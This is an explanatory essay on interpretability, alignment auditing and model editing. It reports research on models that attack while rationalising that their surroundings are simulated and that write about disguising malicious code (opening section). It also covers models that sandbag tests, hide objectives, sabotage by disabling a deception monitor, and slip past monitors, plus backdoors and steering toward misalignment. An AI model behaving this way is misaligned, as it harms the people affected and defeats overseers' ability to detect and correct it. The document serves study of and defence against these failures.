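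The model also defended its claim about the simulation with poor arguments. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a person who uses AI to write code would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had been honestly confused, it would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that allows it to continue.

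Another possible explanation is that a model suspected the replays were simulations, which they were, and so discounted the new information. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Such suspicion doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked and then attacked anyway. The researchers could not establish the reason without detailed information about its training, but they suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

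Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

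The written reasoning often didn't mention harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Someone who tried to find attacks by searching the text for such reasoning would have missed many of them.

The reasoning could still be useful. In one of the three runs where Mythos 5 ignored the instruction not to attack, it wrote about how to disguise its malicious code, so a reader could have learned what it was about to do, whatever its reasons were. An automatic monitor that accepts a model's excuses would do worse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look acceptable. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important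 evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

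## Whether inspecting a model can show that it is safe

An explanation can accurately describe what a model computes but cover only a small part of the model. Such a partial explanation may reveal a danger, but the second premise of the argument from explanation to safety also requires the explanation to cover enough of the model to rule a danger out.

### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to think that interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for advanced AI, and perhaps the only one. He reasoned that a deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking its internal computation would be much harder, so developers should inspect that computation. In 2025 he rejected this argument. He thinks it correctly describes the weaknesses of behavioural tests, but that people who make it don't hold interpretability to the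 same standard.

Current tools miss things, and researchers can't tell how much because they have no known correct explanation of a model to check their results against. Models seem to contain some clean, understandable structure alongside many special cases and partly learned heuristics. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that known tools can't read it. Nobody knows whether ruling out a mechanism for deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99% of it. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks failing to show this is very weak evidence that the model is aligned.

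Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Probes need so little compute that they can run on every answer and pass suspicious cases to a slower check, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought. Internal tools can also improve behavioural tests and help researchers work out why a model behaved strangely. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's pessimism is about research by humans, and he says he can't predict what a huge number of AIs doing research might discover.

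Some safety researchers doubt that interpretability will be decisive even when it yields evidence of a problem. A company that finds signs of deception in a model's activations may need to convince others, who may not believe the finding until they see the model misbehave.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models contain a harmful mechanism, so the chance that a particular model is harmful is 10% before anyone inspects it. Suppose also that inspection never raises a false alarm. If it catches 30% of harmful mechanisms, it will flag 30 of the harmful models and pass the other 70, along with all 900 harmless ones. The chance that a model with a clean result is harmful is then

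70 / (70 + 900) = 7.2%

The inspection has lowered the chance of harm by less than three percentage points. If it caught 95% of harmful mechanisms, only five harmful models would pass, and the chance would fall to 5/905, or 0.6%. For a prior chance p and a detection rate d, the formula is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

To get from 10% to 1 in 10,000, the inspection would have to catch about 99.9% of harmful mechanisms.

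An inspection that misses 70% of harmful models can still prove that a model is harmful, as long as it never flags a harmless one. Even a low rate of false alarms makes a flag much less reliable. If 100 out of 1,000 models were harmful, the inspection would flag 30 of them. If it also flagged 5% of the harmless models, that would add 45 false alarms, and only 40% of the flagged models would be harmful.

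The same arithmetic supports Nanda's case for combining safeguards, as long as they miss different harmful models. Suppose behavioural tests catch 50% of harmful models and inspection catches 30%. If the two are independent, 35 of the 100 harmful models pass both, and a model that passes both has a 3.7% chance of being harmful. But if inspection catches only models that the tests also catch, 50 harmful models pass both and the chance is 5.3%, the same as with the tests alone.

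All of this depends on knowing the detection rate, which researchers can measure only on models whose dangers they already know, usually because they planted them. By the rule of three, researchers who catch all 60 of 60 planted dangers can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least about 95%. To show a rate of at least 99.9% with the same confidence, they would have to catch all of about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to real dangers that resemble the planted ones.

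### Audits with a known answer

Researchers estimate detection rates with auditing games like the one Olah's team played with image networks. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game with a language model. Marks's team trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model might add chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give such recipes high scores. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

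Three out of four is encouraging, but it's a very small sample, and all four teams studied the same model. People also can't play the game again once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played it instead. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. However, it had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

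Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a similar model from the public 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. After they trained it to resist attempts to make it confess, all the simple behavioural methods they tried failed. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited many different flaws, for example by writing needless decimal places or recommending films. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers didn't run an audit, so they don't know whether someone who found the feature would have worked out what the model was doing.

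Other auditors have done much worse. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in the *Auditing games for sandbagging* paper, asked a team to identify which of five models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless. With behavioural methods and deception probes, the auditors classified one model correctly. When they could also train the models further, they got two right, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model harmless. In the first phase, which took 160 person-hours, they were more than 90% sure that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. It is therefore generous to assume that an inspection will raise no false alarms.

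A danger is easier to find when the model doesn't hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade an audit. When one of them was asked to fix a crashing program that monitored AI models for deception, it changed the program so that it no longer checked for deception. A human auditor with the results of an automated behavioural audit distinguished these three models from two harmless ones within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three. It had detected most of the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them.

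### Whether internal tools beat behavioural ones

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many more models. It has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

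The last column of the table below shows the result of the earlier calculation for some of the success rates, as if each were the detection rate for a harmful mechanism with a 10% prior chance of being present.

| Tool given to the agent | Type | Success rate | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with varied prompts | Behavioural | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | Behavioural | 53.2% | 4.9% |
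| Supplying the start of the answer, with varied prompts | Behavioural | 51.6% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary chat only | Behavioural | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% | 7.9% |

Even the best tool would leave almost half of the original risk. The last column is also too optimistic in one respect, because the agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

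The three best tools are all behavioural. They get the model to write something other than a normal reply, in the hope that it will reveal what it has learned to hide. For each tool, a second model writes many different prompts for the agent to use. Without the second model, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour, then applied the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. On these models, internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but text completion with varied prompts reached 86.6%. When the researchers used the stronger method, internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had also been trained with the stronger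 method. On those models, no tool of either type improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that inspect a model's internals can produce good evidence that the investigating agent doesn't use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models toward honesty was harmful because it made them report faults they didn't have, which the agents wasted time investigating.

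Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped. The agent identified a model that was sceptical of AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts with them, compared with one of 16 using ordinary chat. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with a behavioural tool.

On AuditBench, internal tools don't beat the best behavioural ones. It's less clear why they seemed so important in Anthropic's earlier game. One possible reason is that Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the documents that taught the model about the flaws, whereas AuditBench used a standard one. The earlier agents could also search the training data. A developer auditing its own model can do both, so AuditBench may underestimate what a developer could find, though it's probably a better guide for outsiders who have only the weights.

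### Planted dangers and natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on a narrow subject can leave an obvious trace in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour that develops more diffusely during ordinary training may be harder to spot.

Tests can also make an inspection tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this can happen because planting a behaviour in a model often damages its general abilities. They took 80 small models that followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and made new versions with a gentler training method. They tested both versions with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into likely next words. The tool's ability to reveal the rule tended to improve most in the models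 whose general abilities had improved most. In another set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and the tool's performance was 0.76.

A detection rate measured on planted behaviours could be higher or lower than the true rate for natural behaviours. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the tools' benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. To find out, researchers would need to test the tools on dangerous behaviours that arose naturally and were discovered some other way, which would leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

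Better tools will not solve the problem in every case. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that whoever trains certain kinds of neural network can hide a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. An inspector would flag networks with such a backdoor hardly more often than networks without one, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that a network has no backdoor. The proof concerns backdoors hidden on purpose and doesn't cover current language models.

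### Clean results on simplified copies

Large models are so complicated that researchers often study a simplified copy, which may leave out a danger present in the original. For example, they can replace a model's activations with the version that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds from its features.

Suppose a model behaves well on 999,999 of a million prompts and helps with a cyberattack on the remaining one. A copy that behaves well on all million matches the model 99.9999% of the time. Someone who inspects the copy, finds no danger and concludes that the model is safe will be wrong. Researchers usually build the copy to match the model on ordinary text, so leaving out a very rare behaviour barely worsens the match.

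Small errors inside the copy can also have large effects. Imagine a neuron that computes 50a₁ − 100a₂ + 151 from two activations, and outputs 0 if the result is negative:

| | a₁ | a₂ | Result | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplified copy | 0.98 | 2.01 | −1 | 0 |

The copy's activations are within 2% of the originals, but the neuron is active only in the model. If that neuron triggers something harmful, an inspector studying the copy won't see it. Researchers can add the missing 0.02 and −0.01 back in so that the copy behaves exactly like the model, but the copy then contains a component that nobody has explained, and that component could cause the harm.

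*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, gives an early example of an incomplete explanation. Researchers studying a two-layer model revised their account of one behaviour four times, and it still recovered only 86% of the model's performance. The essay also argues that a complete list of a model's features wouldn't establish safety. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that simply recognises guns. Dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many ordinary features working together, so a list of features wouldn't reveal them, just as a list of atoms doesn't reveal that a substance is poisonous.

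If an inspection finds no danger in a copy of a model, researchers can make that result count by using the copy in place of the original. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from that part and discard the rest. Nanda accepts this in principle but doubts that anyone is close to doing it. He also warns that a feature's exact strength could carry information missing from its label, so a danger might survive in the part that researchers think they understand. The new system would also have to work well enough for people to choose it over the original.

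### The objection that nobody can predict a model without running it

Some critics see a more basic obstacle to inspection, because they expect advanced AI systems to be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out a system's future state is to go through all the steps that lead to it. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through every day in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting how a forest will respond to a new species, because too many things interact. The critics expect AI systems to be like forests, since their behaviour depends on everything they encounter. If so, the only way to learn exactly what a model will do is to run it in the environment where people will use it, where any dangerous behaviour could harm them.

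One reply is that AI researchers, unlike ecologists, can copy the network they study, record all its activations and run it again with a single change. The critics answer that this makes research faster but can't create a shortcut where none exists.

A better reply is that an inspector doesn't need to predict everything. For example, one rule for generating a sequence of numbers is to halve a number if it's even, and triple it and add one if it's odd. Starting from 27, the sequence peaks at 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The obvious way to find this out is to do all 111 steps. But it's easy to prove, without running the rule, that no starting number ever leads to two odd numbers in a row, because tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number.

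Some safety properties may be simple enough to verify even if the model's behaviour as a whole is unpredictable. For instance, a company might want to know that an AI system can never transfer money without a person's approval. Engineers can check this by reading the ordinary software that connects the model to the bank, without predicting anything the model writes. Critics who make the irreducibility argument favour restrictions of this kind. "The model will never deceive anyone" would be much harder to verify, because deception can take so many forms and depends on what the other person believes. The irreducibility argument is therefore strongest against attempts to verify a model's good intentions from its weights alone.

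### Turning understanding into proof

A proof would avoid the problem of unexamined parts, because it covers every input of a given kind. Trying all the inputs is also a proof, but it is usually far too slow. Researchers therefore use their understanding of the network to look for *compact proofs*, which take much less work to check.

Take a tiny network whose input x is any number from 0 to 1. Two neurons each compute 10x, and the network subtracts one result from the other. Suppose an output above 5 would be dangerous. Someone who looks at the neurons separately knows only that each gives a number from 0 to 10, so the output could be anything from −10 to 10. This doesn't rule out the danger. Someone who notices that both neurons compute the same thing can write

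10x − 10x = 0

The output is always 0, so a one-line proof shows that the network is safe for infinitely many inputs. The proof works only if the explanation is faithful. If the second neuron actually computed 2x, the proof would fail because the two neurons would not cancel, and the output would be 8x, which can reach 8.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation of the card-shuffling networks this way, and it gave a useful guarantee for about half of them. Those networks were small enough that a computer could try every input anyway, which it could never do for a language model.

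Large networks also have many layers, and excess caution in a proof compounds from one layer to the next. If a proof allowed for twice as much variation as necessary at every layer, then after 30 layers it would allow for 2³⁰ (about a billion) times too much and could no longer rule anything out. Understanding each layer better would reduce the excess, but researchers would need that understanding for nearly the whole network.

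Anyone trying to prove that a language model is safe would also have to state exactly what they wanted to prove, and nobody has a precise definition of harmful text. The proof might have to cover something narrower, such as whether the model can ever output a particular password, and a model that satisfied that guarantee could still do harm in other ways.

Barez and colleagues recommend aiming for a complete understanding of a model when the long-term goal is to guarantee that it has no harmful behaviour. They consider this approach more robust to deception than methods designed for immediate use, but much harder to scale. Its results still come mainly from small, controlled experiments, and it is unclear whether they will apply to leading models.

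## Cases where understanding a model gave control over it

Developers can change part of a model without understanding all of it. The argument that explaining a model makes it safer assumes only that people who know the cause of a problem can correct it without creating new problems elsewhere. Researchers have tested this assumption by finding the part of a model that holds a fact, a topic or a habit, changing that part, and measuring both the intended effect and the damage. Several of these changes worked. It is harder to show that they worked because researchers understood the model, since ordinary training or a clear instruction might have had the same effect.

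### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They gave the model the start of a sentence about where the tower is and ran it in three ways:

1. They ran it normally and recorded its activations as it predicted "Seattle".
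2. They added random noise to the tower's name, which usually made the model answer wrongly.
3. They kept the noise but restored the recorded activations at a single token in a single layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, those activations carried information that the model needed.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of one middle layer at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 of those points. The MLPs contributed much more to this effect than attention did.

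Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs work roughly like a lookup table. Activations that represent the subject go in as a *key*, and information about the subject comes out as a *value*. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix so that the key for the Space Needle produces a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

A toy version shows how this works and what can go wrong. Let the weights be W = (2, 1), and let a positive output mean Seattle and a negative one Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. To turn it into −2, add

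(wanted output − current output) × key / (key·key) = (−2 − 2) × (1, 0) / 1 = (−4, 0)

The weights become (−2, 1), and the model now gives Paris as the Space Needle's location. Suppose that Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has the key (0.6, 0.8). Its output used to be 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, but it is now −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, so the model gives Paris as the market's location too. ROME reduces this interference by using a formula that accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text.

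Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false facts, one at a time, against fine-tuning the model on the same facts:

| Method | New fact more likely than the old one | Same test, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |

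ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. For example, when the edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two other methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, but ROME did not.

These results support the idea that understanding gives control, though the edits are shallow in some ways. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not teach it that a famous landmark in Paris is the Space Needle, which takes a separate edit. Human readers also found edited models' text somewhat less fluent than text from models with limited fine-tuning.

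Barez and colleagues sketch how the same steps could remove a backdoor, which is more dangerous than a false fact about a tower. In their example, a web service reveals its administrator's password whenever a prompt begins with a secret trigger. The developer traces the password to one MLP and edits it so that the model ends its answer instead of revealing the password. The example is hypothetical, and the developer already knows the trigger, which in practice is the hardest thing to find.

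### Editing thousands of facts

A developer maintaining a product would need to make many corrections, and the side effects of those corrections add up. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. After the edits with ROME, the model gave only 64% of the new facts a higher probability than the old ones. The older editing methods also pushed the model's scores on general language tests towards zero.

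AlphaEdit allows only changes that do not affect a list of facts to be preserved. In the toy model, the direction (0.8, −0.6) has a dot product of zero with the market's key, so adding any multiple of it does not change the market's output. Adding −5 times this direction changes the weights from (2, 1) to (−2, 4). The output for the Space Needle is then −2, as before, but the output for the market is −1.2 + 3.2 = 2, so the market stays in Seattle.

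The toy model also shows the limit of this method. If a second landmark needed protection and its key pointed in a different direction, no change to the two weights could protect both landmarks and still move the Space Needle. Real matrices can protect keys in many more directions, but still a limited number.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases and kept its general abilities. Its accuracy on similar subjects still fell from 89% to 68%. Fang and colleagues prove that an edit leaves the protected facts unchanged, but they estimate the protected facts from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, and a model stores far more than that.

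Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then tested more edits. At 5,000 edits, the success rate was about 49% in all four models. It recovered to 98% in one model by 10,000 edits, but they could not say whether this recovery was real. Llama 3's score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of which requests to refuse also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, so a developer correcting only facts could weaken the model's safety training without noticing.

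The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models' designs break the method's assumptions. Gemma 2, for instance, rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the token's activations, so an edit no longer has the effect the formula predicts. Even models with high scores often wrote incoherent text after being edited. The researchers could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

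Later training can undo edits too. In one comparison in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), a light form of fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 100 edits by 10 percentage points with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, and by 35 points with AlphaEdit. This is probably because AlphaEdit stores its changes in directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use, and later training is free to overwrite them.

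The comparison with fine-tuning has also changed since 2022. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that earlier researchers had trained a model on one fact at a time until the model learned it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Developers normally go through all their training data several times in small batches. Going through the facts repeatedly was enough to raise one fine-tuning method's success on 1,000 facts from 75% to nearly 100%.

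Yang and colleagues then chose which part of each model to train by trying every option, including all 160 in Llama 3. After 3,000 edits, their fine-tuning method succeeded 99% of the time on a standard set of facts, compared with 65% for AlphaEdit. On two other models, AlphaEdit succeeded less than 4% of the time, while theirs still reached 99%. They also used it to put 100,000 facts into a model with 72 billion weights, whose general score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. The success rate for the new facts dropped to 58% when the question was reworded.

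This doesn't overturn the comparison by Meng and colleagues, who made one edit at a time. But the best method for the job a developer is more likely to have relies on trial and error. Nearly any part of the model could store the new facts, which strengthens the doubt *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raised about whether locating a fact tells you where to edit it.

### Removing a topic

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that removes a whole subject, such as uranium, directly from a model's weights. Editing facts one by one works poorly for this because nobody can list everything a model knows about a subject. PISCES relies on an MLP's output being a weighted sum of fixed lists of numbers in the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder can split each list into features, just as it splits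 activations.

Suppose someone wants a model to forget Harry Potter:

1. They look for features that make words such as "Hogwarts" more likely, and check the candidates by hand.
2. They measure how strongly each list in the MLP contains those features. Say the strongest has a value of 4, and they decide to edit every list with at least half that value.
3. One list contains the Harry Potter feature at strength 3 and a feature for boarding schools at strength 2. They change the 3 to −4 and leave the 2 alone, then rebuild the list and put it back into the model.

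A list with the feature at strength 1.5 would stay unchanged. Editing every list would remove more of the topic, but rebuilding a list introduces small errors, and thousands of these errors can damage the model.

The table compares PISCES with RMU and ELM, which remove topics by fine-tuning, and with AlphaEdit. The scores come from a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and are percentages of its scores before the change.

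| Method | Questions about the removed topic (lower is better) | Questions about similar topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14% | 84% | 97% |
| ELM | 15% | 54% | 89% |
| RMU | 22% | 77% | 92% |
| AlphaEdit | 25% | 40% | 57% |

PISCES removed the topic about as well as ELM, but it did much less damage to neighbouring topics. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried to teach the models the topic again and found PISCES 28% to 38% more robust to this than the other methods.

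This is probably the best case in which looking inside a model improved control over it, because precision is what one would expect understanding to provide. PISCES seems to have only a small advantage in removing the topic itself. When *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compared the methods on eight topics, the two models answered 6.5% and 5.3% of open-ended questions correctly after PISCES, and 8.2% and 4.8% after RMU. PISCES also works only if the sparse autoencoder has clean features for the topic. A topic such as persuasion may not have them, because it lacks the distinctive vocabulary of Harry Potter. Barez and colleagues warn that some of the knowledge may remain accessible through certain prompts, with nothing to alert the developer.

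### Steering away from flattery

Many unwanted behaviours are habits rather than pieces of knowledge. A model that flatters people may give the right answer, then abandon it when the user objects. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells someone who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that the fainting was probably just stress.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, looked for a direction in the activations that would reduce flattery. They wrote each multiple-choice question twice, ending one copy with the letter of the flattering answer and the other with the letter of the other answer, and averaged the difference in activations at that letter across questions. The two copies were identical up to that letter, so most unrelated differences cancelled out.

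They then added or subtracted this vector while Llama 2 was writing. When someone told the model that people should eat only dessert at every meal, it called this a great idea with the vector added and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

The multiple-choice results were much less impressive. These are the average probabilities that the version with 13 billion weights gave to the flattering answer on 50 new questions:

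| Instruction to the model | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Avoid flattery | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Flatter the user | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Subtracting the vector lowered flattery a little more than an instruction did, and combining the two lowered it slightly more. But adding the vector also lowered flattery, when it should have raised it. Other habits were easier to control. Steering moved the score for willingness to accept changes from developers from 0.57 down to 0.45 or up to 0.83, depending on the direction.

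The flattery vector increased or decreased flattery in free-form answers as intended, according to GPT-4's ratings. Fine-tuning, by contrast, worked well on multiple-choice questions about flattery but did not carry over to free-form answers. Steering had little effect on scores on a test of general knowledge, although stronger steering made the writing worse.

It is debatable how much understanding this involves. The researchers knew a direction that separates flattering answers from honest ones, but not why the model flatters people or what else the direction represents. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them. A vector that stops working produces no error message, so a developer would still need to keep testing the model's answers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over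 LLM Sycophancy* (2026) still uses the method of Panickssery and colleagues as a baseline, and proposes a new method to make flattery rise and fall steadily with the setting.

### Changing a model's character

Anthropic's *persona vectors* method automates this procedure. A developer describes a trait in ordinary words, and a program produces the contrasting examples and calculates the vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or to suppress it without retraining. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, one for each end of psychology's five main personality dimensions, and found that they could combine them by addition.

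The most important use so far concerns *emergent misalignment*. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it can start to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. OpenAI researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that they named the "toxic persona". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this name with much more than a list of texts that activate the feature. The feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play a different character. Turning up the feature also pushed the original model towards misalignment more than turning up any other feature did.

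*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on bad examples had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to its level before fine-tuning.

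This is strong evidence that the features affect the behaviour, since changes in both directions had the predicted result. However, the 62% is a maximum, and other features had less effect. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so the misalignment returns when steering stops.

OpenAI's researchers also restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. A developer who has already noticed the problem therefore doesn't need to find the feature to fix it. The feature is more useful for detecting the problem and tracing its origin. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination, which suggests that developers might filter such stories out of the training data.

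### Probes in products

Some companies already use readings of a model's internals in public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added probes to the deployed versions of Gemini. The company can use a probe's reading to decide when to stop an answer or run the kind of slower second check that Nanda recommends, though the probe doesn't change the model itself.

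An invented example shows why this is worth doing even with a mediocre probe. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and the probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. If the company blocked everything the probe flagged, more than 99% of the blocked conversations would be harmless, so it sends them to a second, more expensive model instead. This model also catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones are still flagged after the second check, and the second model reads only about 1% of all conversations.

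Here the company can prevent harm without knowing how to correct its cause. It needs only a sufficiently accurate reading and a decision about what to do next. The reading is the weak point because, as Barez and colleagues point out, legitimate reasoning can look suspicious.

### What simpler methods achieve

People can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it, which means writing the request in its instructions. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as a topic or a style, into its answers. Prompting beat most methods that change a model's activations, and sparse autoencoders did especially badly. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that prompting often outperforms methods that require access to a model's internals, and that it works better as models get better at following instructions.

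Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in 2025. Ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It now prefers to pick a practical task with a measurable result and test whether a method that uses the model's internals beats the simplest alternative.

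The case against sparse autoencoders has weakened a little since then. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) repeated the AxBench comparison with a better way of choosing and labelling features, based on examples of the desired concept. Sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. So poor labels caused part of the earlier failure, as the coffee feature that responded to coffins would suggest. But a method that needs labelled examples to find the right feature loses some of its appeal, because anyone with those examples can use them for fine-tuning.

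These comparisons are a little unfair to internal methods, because asking a model to mention a topic is easy, whereas developers have not been able to remove deception by asking. Models may also lose track of their instructions in long conversations, and attackers can find prompts that override them. Anyone who downloads a model can delete its instructions or switch off steering, so for models with public weights, only changes to the weights are included in the download. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so ROME and PISCES still have to outperform it.

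### Who holds the controls

Anyone who can subtract a flattery vector can also add it. Vetter and colleagues turned down features to repair misaligned models, and turned up the same kind of features to make well-behaved models harmful. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that people could use direct editing to put misinformation or bias into a model. More precise methods make such misuse harder for others to notice because the edits have fewer side effects. Barez and colleagues therefore want developers to control who can edit deployed models and to keep records that others can check.

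Steering a model requires access to its internals, which its developer has and anyone can get if the weights are public. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. Because the number of possible prompts is limited, they can produce only a scattered set of exact states, and adding a vector almost certainly moves the model to a state outside that set. So when researchers break a model's safeguards by steering it, they have not shown that a user could do the same with a prompt. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since a prompt might produce the same harmful answer from a different internal state.

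Some safety researchers worry more about understanding a model without being able to correct it. If researchers can see a model's reasoning in more detail but can't reliably change it, the model is no safer, and its developer may have learned how to make the next one more powerful.

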